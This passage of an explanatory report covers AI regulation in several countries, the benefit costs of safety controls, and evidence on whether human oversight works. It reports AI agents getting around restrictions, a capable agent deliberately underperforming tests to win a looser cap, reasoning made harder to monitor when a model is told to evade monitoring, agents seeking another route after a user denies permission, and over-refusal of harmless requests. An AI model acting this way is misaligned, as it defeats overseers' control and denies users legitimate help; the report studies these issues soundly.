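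Companies have been more willing to sign. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had endorsed ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles, so they are neither law nor government policy (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

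The binding measures Burnham promised at home mostly concern organisations that might be attacked. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to meet tougher security standards and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences in places such as schools and hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this approach resilience. It preserves almost all of AI's benefits and helps even if the attacker uses a foreign model, but it does not require any developer to show that it can stop its own agents.

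### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea chose a single law for the whole economy, the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it applies its main duties to a list of sensitive uses, but it bans nothing and its penalties are far smaller.

The act calls a system "high-impact" if it may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and operates in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loan assessment, school grading and government decisions about public services. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

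The provider of a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and arrange for people to supervise it. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's act, the act does not list what the supervisors must be able to do, and it leaves the details to the ministry. The duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic system is normally a "user", so it does not have the duties that EU law would place on it as a deployer.

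Human involvement can also affect whether the act's main duties apply. When the law took effect, Korean media reported that the ministry would generally not treat a system as high-impact if a person made the final decision, and that the clearest candidates for the high-impact category were cars able to drive without a human standing by. This concentrates the burden on systems where nobody would otherwise catch an error. But a company can easily avoid the duties by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends.

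Separate safety duties apply to the most capable systems. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU's, and the implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could cause serious harm. The developer does not need a licence, but must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the ministry.

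The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company can be fined for not telling users that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, for not appointing a representative in Korea if it is a large foreign company required to have one, or for ignoring a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that provides no human supervision therefore faces no fine unless the ministry investigates and issues an order, and the company ignores it. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's 3% rule allows a fine of up to $600 million, 30,000 times the Korean maximum.

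The government also promised that for at least the first year it would impose no fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious rights violations. This gives companies time to learn the new rules, but it also means nobody can yet tell how the ministry will use its powers. The Korean act is therefore weak evidence for or against light binding duties.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

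Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act took full effect that September. It sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, with every Cabinet minister as a member, and requires a national plan for developing and using AI. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for those that do not.

The government had two main reasons for this. First, it argued that existing laws already punish many harmful uses. Using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of money is fraud, for example, and a company that leaks personal data breaks the privacy law. Second, it thought Japan was falling behind. A government survey published in 2024 found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Ministers wanted Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and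 feared that new penalties would discourage companies further.

The survey is better evidence that people in Japan were slow to use AI than that light regulation would change this. Japan had no AI law at the time, so something else must have been the main obstacle. Public distrust may be part of it, and stricter rules could conceivably reduce that distrust.

Under the act, the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images, the Cabinet Office asked Musk's company X to improve its safeguards. A large company may well comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the government. If it refuses, officials must find a violation of another law or ask parliament for a new one. The act partly provides for this by requiring the government to review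 how the law is working and take further measures if necessary.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore gives the most practical detail on when a person should intervene. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit their AI agents' tools and data in advance, keep a way to take the agents offline, and decide which actions need human approval.

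The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes steps, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's health, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also be a reason to call in a person.

An online shop could apply this to a customer service agent. The agent may look up orders and draft replies alone, because mistakes there do little harm. It may change a delivery address, since the customer can change it back before the parcel leaves. It needs approval to erase a customer's account. Suspending an account is a harder case, because staff can restore it within minutes but the customer may miss an urgent order in the meantime. The framework has no formula for such cases, so the shop has to decide.

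This gives up much less benefit than requiring approval for every step, and it probably leads to better approvals. When Claude Code's users saw too many permission prompts, they approved nearly all of them. The framework warns that reviewers may trust an agent too much, and it advises organisations to check whether their oversight works.

Judging actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. If the shop lets its agent refund up to $20 without approval, a manipulated agent could make 10,000 such refunds and lose $200,000, so the shop would also need a daily limit or an alarm for unusual totals. Because the shop sets these limits itself, it may be too lax about actions that harm its customers. It is still responsible under existing law, but nobody can fine it merely for ignoring the framework.

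### What light duties save and what they risk

| | Who decides how much control is enough | What binds | What could bring stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Existing regulators; for frontier models, mainly the developer | Data protection, equality, consumer and online safety law | A G20 agreement, or pressure from Parliament after an incident |
| **South Korea** | The provider, subject to the science ministry | The AI Basic Act, with fines of up to 30 million won after the grace period | The end of the grace period, or a decree that widens the act's coverage |
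| **Japan** | The company, with government guidance | Existing law, and a duty to cooperate that carries no penalty | The government's review of the act, or a company that ignores advice |
| **Singapore** | The organisation using the agent | Existing law | A specific harm that advice fails to prevent |

In 2024 Singapore banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns, but left most other uses of generative AI to guidance and existing law.

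Light duties preserve AI's benefits most clearly by letting people use a system without waiting for permission. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure measures the value of AI, not of light rules, and the committee argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. Still, a rule that delayed adoption across the whole economy would probably be expensive.

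Advice is also easier to correct than law. Singapore can revise its framework as soon as AI agents change, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation to postpone duties that companies were not ready for. Wrongly blocking a model is also an especially poor trade-off for a small country. If Singapore blocked an American model, its people would lose the benefit, but the model would keep running elsewhere and could still cause harm that reached Singapore.

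The main objection to light duties is delay. South Korea passed its act in December 2024 and will impose no fines before 2027. If the G20 agrees to a compact in November 2027 and Britain then starts on a bill, binding British rules might not apply until 2028 or later. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That pace makes such delays riskier, because several generations of models may arrive while legislators are still drafting.

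A government could reduce this problem by taking emergency powers now and using them only when necessary. Parliament could, for example, let ministers demand access to a model and suspend its use in Britain if tests revealed a serious danger. Until ministers used the power, companies would lose little except some certainty about their British sales. A suspension would not stop training in California or recall an open model, but it could keep a dangerous agent out of British hospitals and power stations while people worked out what was wrong. South Korea's ministry can already order a company to stop a violation, although a company that stood to earn millions by continuing might choose to pay the $20,000 fine.

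## How much benefit does control cost?

Disagreements about regulating powerful AI are mostly about four questions: how much control reduces the benefits of AI, whether required human oversight gives people control, whether developers can show before release that a system is controllable, and how much catastrophic risk a benefit can justify. The first is the easiest to put numbers on, though many of the numbers come from companies that bear the cost of control.

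How much human control slows a task depends largely on which steps need approval. Suppose a coding agent finishes a task in 20 minutes and takes 40 actions. If a person approves every action, taking 15 seconds each time, the approvals add 10 minutes, or 50%. If she approves only the 4 actions that are irreversible, they add one minute, or 5%. The delay can be much longer if she is away from her desk, since a single request sent while she is at lunch can hold up the task for an hour.

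*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. At 15 seconds each, 200 prompts take 50 minutes. Agent platforms have responded by asking for approval less often and making their requests more useful. For example, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents asks for plain confirmation of simple actions but lets the operator change the details of more complex ones before they run.

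*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much to review. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and β the speed at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If h is smaller than c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / 2βh, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose 15 seconds of a reviewer's time costs 25 cents, the expected harm is 7.5 cents and β is 1.5. The agent should then take 78% of its actions alone, and the person should review about 9 of the 40. The formula treats all actions alike, so it can't be used to choose the 9. It also assumes that a review catches the error, which is far from certain.

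### How much freedom to allow

A rule can also set a limit, such as a spending cap, and let the agent decide everything within it. Economists call it a delegation problem when someone has to decide how much freedom to give an agent that knows more than they do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the standard model of delegation to AI.

In the model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The agent knows the right action and the person does not. But the agent prefers an action that is higher by b, its bias. The person's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. She has three options:

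- With full freedom, the agent always overshoots by b, and the loss is b².
- With a fixed order, she ignores the agent's knowledge and always chooses the midpoint, 1/2. The average loss is 1/12.
- With a cap, the agent chooses freely up to a limit. The best limit is 1 − b, and the average loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

For example, an agent that sets advertising budgets between €0 and €1,000 and tends to spend €200 too much has a bias of 0.2, so the best cap is €800. If the right budget is €300, the agent spends €500 and the cap makes no difference. If it is €700, the agent would spend €900 but is held to €800, which halves the error. If it is €950, the cap makes the result worse, because the agent spends €150 too little. The cap takes effect whenever the right budget is above €600, and in those cases the right budget averages €800, which is why €800 is the best cap.

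| Bias | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed order | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the cap is also 0.5. The agent always prefers a value at least that high, so it always chooses exactly 0.5 and has no freedom left.

A rule can be worse than no rule even when the agent is biased, which is the most useful result for a regulator. A fixed order does more damage than full freedom until the bias reaches about 0.29, because it ignores everything the agent knows. The best cap removes 4b/3 of the loss, where b is the bias. That is 27% at a bias of 0.2 but only 7% at 0.05. Limits on an agent with little bias therefore gain very little, and the right amount of freedom shrinks gradually as the bias grows. This supports rules that get stricter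 as risk rises, if somebody can estimate the bias.

Usually nobody can measure the bias precisely. Bergemann and colleagues show that the best cap then depends on how uncertain the bias is as well as on its average. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is about 0.78, compared with 0.80 when the bias is known to be 0.2.

Testing the agent first may not help. If more capable agents are also more biased, the regulator wants a tighter cap for them, but a capable agent can deliberately do badly on the test to get the looser cap. In the model, the regulator then does just as well with one cap for everyone. If more capable agents are less biased, testing works perfectly, because a weak agent cannot fake ability. Most laws that use tiers become stricter as capability rises, which gives capable agents a reason to hide their ability. A threshold based on training computation,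 like the EU's, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on test scores.

The model leaves out a lot. *Random Cap* (2026), a study of a similar model, notes that its results depend on the squared loss and on a constant bias. If the bias varies with the situation, the best rule may need a lower limit as well as an upper one. The agent in the model also knows the right action perfectly, and errors can't exceed the range from 0 to 1, so there are no catastrophes. Most importantly, the agent in the model can't get around the cap, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested often got around their restrictions. A cap of €800 might not limit such an agent at all.

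### What safeguards cost in use

Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests by training them on examples of refusals, and this can damage other abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *Safety Tax*. They took an openly available model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, trained it further on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds, and then tested it on mathematics and science.

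| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After examples with short, flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The flat refusals lowered the model's score by 30.9 points, more than it had gained from learning to reason. The longer examples lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

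Better methods have since reduced this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites the safety examples to resemble the model's own way of reasoning, and reports 30.2% better reasoning accuracy than ordinary training on the flat refusals. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train safety and reasoning together and remove the part of each safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. But it refused 47.7% of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, up from 4.7%, and extra training on harmless questions brought this down only to 22.3%. Refusals would be much rarer in ordinary use. Still, some of the lost benefit now seems to come from unnecessary refusals instead of wrong answers.

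Filters that screen a model's conversations are another common safeguard, and their drawbacks have shrunk sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer version, a check that takes very little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

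The loss of benefit varies widely around that average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in a test, but 26% of the hard ones. A research chemist might therefore find the model useless, even though a student would hardly notice the filter. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem is at least partly due to limited computing power.

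Models are similarly uneven in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same requests for help with protein design, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ran from less than 1% to about 95%. The researchers work for a company that has an interest in fewer refusals, but their most useful finding does not depend on the overall rate. They subtracted each model's refusal rate for harmless requests from its rate for risky ones, to measure how well it told them apart. Grok 4.20 did this best, although it was only seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than earlier versions because it refused more of the harmless requests without catching more of the risky ones.

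*BioFirewall* (2026) compares three Claude models on biological sequences:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and about a sixth as many harmless sequences. A regulator that required only a high refusal rate for toxins would accept either model, even though Sonnet 5 hinders researchers far more.

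Anthropic gave up a large benefit for the sake of control when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model, Opus 5, answered them instead. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter and cut these substitutions by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. If so, the broad filter let everyone else use the model sooner, though biologists lost much of its benefit. A law that only lets officials approve or refuse a model would rule out this compromise.

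Biologists could see when another model had taken over, but Fable 5 also had hidden limits on helping people develop frontier AI models. Users who don't know about a limit won't know to look for a better tool, and may mistake the weaker result for the best the model can do. Anthropic later made these limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the filters.

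### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People or another model can check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, checking the reasoning worked substantially better than checking only actions and answers.

Readable reasoning can require extra computing. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". This cost is fairly mild, since the user pays more but gets an answer of about the same quality.

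Control could come to require giving up more benefit, judging by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Customers also want models that need fewer steps. Forkast, a trade news site, adds that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that leaves less readable traces.

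According to OpenAI, Astra is also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, so it may be both more trustworthy and harder to check. A regulator that accepted this trade-off would be relying on good behaviour in tests while losing some ability to notice bad behaviour later.

A model can become more capable without its reasoning becoming less readable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and readability in the small models it examined, and its direction varied with the model and the subject. A model's design probably matters more than its capability, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already called for research into which designs make reasoning harder to monitor. Requiring readable reasoning would sacrifice little benefit as long as the best models write out their reasoning anyway, but much more if a design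 without written reasoning performed far better.

### Compliance costs and late launches in Europe

Figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are mostly forecasts, because the main duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2021 the European Commission expected an average high-risk system to be worth about €170,000, and a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 making it meet the requirements. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

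A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many products as a large company can. This helps explain why the EU later simplified the requirement for smaller firms.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used some of the same research to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the high-risk rules cover only a small share of AI systems, and that many companies would do part of the work anyway. The two sides disagreed about assumptions, and neither had measured the actual costs.

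Launch dates are easier to establish than costs:

| Product | United States | European Union | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | A dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited EU competition law |
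| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Not licensed to people or companies based there | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

The delays are real, but the explanations for the last two come from companies that were arguing with European regulators at the time. Companies also launch in stages for ordinary reasons, such as translation. The specific disputes all concerned privacy or competition. They show that European law can delay AI products for months, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how much benefit is lost by requiring human control.

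One of the few direct measurements of what people lose when regulators restrict AI comes from Italy, whose privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, partly because the block was easy to evade, and Italians made more use of tools for getting around it. A rule that people could not evade might have caused a larger loss.

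### Self-driving cars

American vehicle safety standards date from the 1960s and assume that a human drives. They required a delivery robot made by the company Nuro to have mirrors and a windscreen, even though it carries groceries and no people. Nuro applied for an exemption in 2018 and received it in February 2020. Such an exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, which is enough for a trial but not for mass production.

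In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) changed its crash protection standards so that cars without a driver's seat no longer needed protection for a driver, but it left other standards unchanged. General Motors asked that year for an exemption to deploy the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. It still had no decision when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. But its subsidiary Cruise had lost its California permits nine months earlier after a serious accident, so the exemption process was probably only part of the reason.

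NHTSA promised in 2025 to decide on exemptions within months and announced plans to rewrite its standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. It also let Amazon's subsidiary Zoox demonstrate robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals on public roads, though Zoox needed a separate exemption to charge passengers.

Meanwhile Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, drove millions of miles in ordinary cars with steering wheels that nobody used. These cars met the old standards, so they needed no exemption. The assumption of a human driver therefore delayed certain designs much more than self-driving itself. States decide whether a car may drive with nobody in the driver's seat. California, for example, requires a communication link to a remote operator.

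Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how self-driving cars drive rather than for their equipment. They must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The company behind the self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while it drives itself. The law thus largely replaces the driver's control with evidence that the car can be trusted and a company to hold responsible. The government plans to bring the full rules into force in the second half of 2027.

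A strict standard can also do harm by delaying a useful technology. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled the choice between allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, partly because the cars improved with use. These results come from a simulation, which leaves out the possibility that early deaths would turn the public against the technology.

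Waymo's crash record is now good enough to make it plausible that delaying driverless cars leads to more injuries. A 2025 comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

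Waymo took part in both studies. Its cars drove in a few mostly sunny cities, so the results may not hold in snow or for other companies' cars. The studies also covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one death over the distance studied. A company would need around 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Crash counts also miss some dangerous behaviour, such as driving past stopped school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, although one update can also correct it.

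If self-driving cars reduced deaths by the same proportion as serious injuries, using them for 1% of American miles would save roughly 330 of the 39,000 people who die on the country's roads each year. That is a fair estimate of how many lives a year's delay might lose at that scale, but a rule that keeps out a worse system than Waymo's saves lives.

### When control adds benefit

Control can also make a product possible. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. One accident is weak evidence, but better control and more openness would probably have been worth far more to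 Cruise than they would have cost.

Companies that use AI agents have similar reasons for caution. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents' unreliability affects how willing organisations are to deploy them. They think governance is increasingly what holds back safe use across organisations. If they are right, a control that makes failures rarer or easier to contain would lead companies to hand over more tasks to agents. The report draws on conversations with industry and does not measure this effect.

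Better evidence comes from an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, published in 2018. They asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them an algorithm that was imperfect but better than most people. Fewer than half chose to use it when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but about seven in ten did when they could adjust each prediction a little. People who could adjust the predictions also made more accurate forecasts, because they relied on the algorithm more.

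The amount people could adjust hardly mattered, since a limit of 2 points attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10. This is encouraging for regulators, because a small amount of control may bring much of the adoption. But an override that changes very little may also reassure people, so a rise in adoption is not evidence that they have useful control.

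## Does required human oversight give control?

Many rules on AI assume that a person with the power to intervene will use it well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that rely on this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't do so reliably.

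Human oversight works only if the overseer notices that something is wrong, understands it, has time to deal with it, has the authority to intervene, and is willing to do so. If each of these conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time.

### Noticing and understanding

Automation bias takes two forms. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they follow its advice although other evidence contradicts it. Green gives the example of London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were.

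The usual worry with AI agents is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's comparison of people with auto mode, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them much worse, but even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so more breaks would not have solved the problem.

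Some prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 reports. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while users get more information about file edits and whole plans. That may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so a high rejection rate does not show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

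The evidence that explanations help people catch an algorithm's mistakes is poor. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

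### Time and authority

People who use AI agents usually have to supervise them while doing their own work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

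Approval rates are hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in over 40%. The interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have learned to watch the work and step in when necessary, or they may have tired of the prompts and given the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

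Overseers may also get worse at the job over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of industrial automation get less practice as the machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to overseers of AI agents. Much of their evidence is about people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so it gives weaker support to the claim that supervising agents has the same effect.

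A person who can refuse a step an AI agent proposes cannot always stop the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies permission. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent might next ask to run a clean-up script that empties it. Reviewers therefore need to be able to forbid the result as well as the command.

### Being willing to act

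In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results for 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose between two applicants twelve times, either to hire someone to add numbers or to lend someone money. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

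The researchers assigned participants to use no AI, a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. They told participants with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The biased generic system still influenced them. They somewhat favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women when using this system. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality.

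They also gave up most of the benefit of the AI's advice. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares their earnings with what they would have earned by always following the recommendation.

| | Without AI | With the generic AI | If they had always followed the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: average repayment on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
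| Hiring: average number of correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The AI's advantage may be overstated, since the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants. Choosing strangers for an adding task is also very different from real recruitment. But follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest a reason to expect similar behaviour at work. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Overseers with full legal power may therefore still not use it against their employer. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

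Some overseers are too quick to intervene in one direction. Green cites evidence that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Judges, like regulators, have a personal reason to lean towards refusal, since a crime committed by a released defendant is far more visible than a needless detention.

### What a reviewer adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

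The result depended on who was better at the task. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two tasks from a single study show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

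Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, a rule that gives a person the final say will help least with systems that outperform people, and it will help less as AI improves.

These experiments do not settle whether oversight is worthwhile, because they mostly measured average performance, and a regulator may care far more about a few severe errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes detecting errors from the more demanding aim of "synergy", in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be valuable if she catches an action that would have wiped a hospital's records.

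Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest stops 4 harmful actions and about 20 useful ones. If fatigue cuts her catch rate to 40%, she still blocks about 20 useful actions but lets 3 harmful ones through instead of 1. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 5% late in their sessions. At that rate, for every 4,000 proposed actions, she would stop 1 harmful action and block about 80 useful ones.

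A tired reviewer may also block fewer useful actions, so the real loss could be smaller. Stopping 2 harms may be well worth losing 20 useful actions if each harm would have destroyed a database. But even when the reviewer is alert, five of every six actions she blocks are harmless. Her colleagues will notice those delays much more than the harms she prevented, and may press her to approve more.

Anthropic's test also gives a rough estimate of how much a person adds to an automatic check. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The test did not measure how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. A specialist protecting her own company's data might also add much more than the testers did.

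### Blame without control

Detroit's police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green recounts that the companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called their investigative work "sloppy." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such an unreliable system.

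The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed and bought the system. The same could happen to the user of an AI agent. If she approves 200 prompts in a day and one of the approved actions deletes the customer database, she is on record as having authorised it, even if she couldn't tell from the prompt what it would do.

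A requirement for human oversight can also make a bad system easier to adopt. Green argues that it reassures the public without fixing the system, and that a ban on "solely" automated decisions encourages organisations to add a person who approves everything. South Korea treats systems leniently if they leave the final decision to a person, which creates the same incentive.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Someone refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can understand them, and to know who is responsible for the decision. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision.

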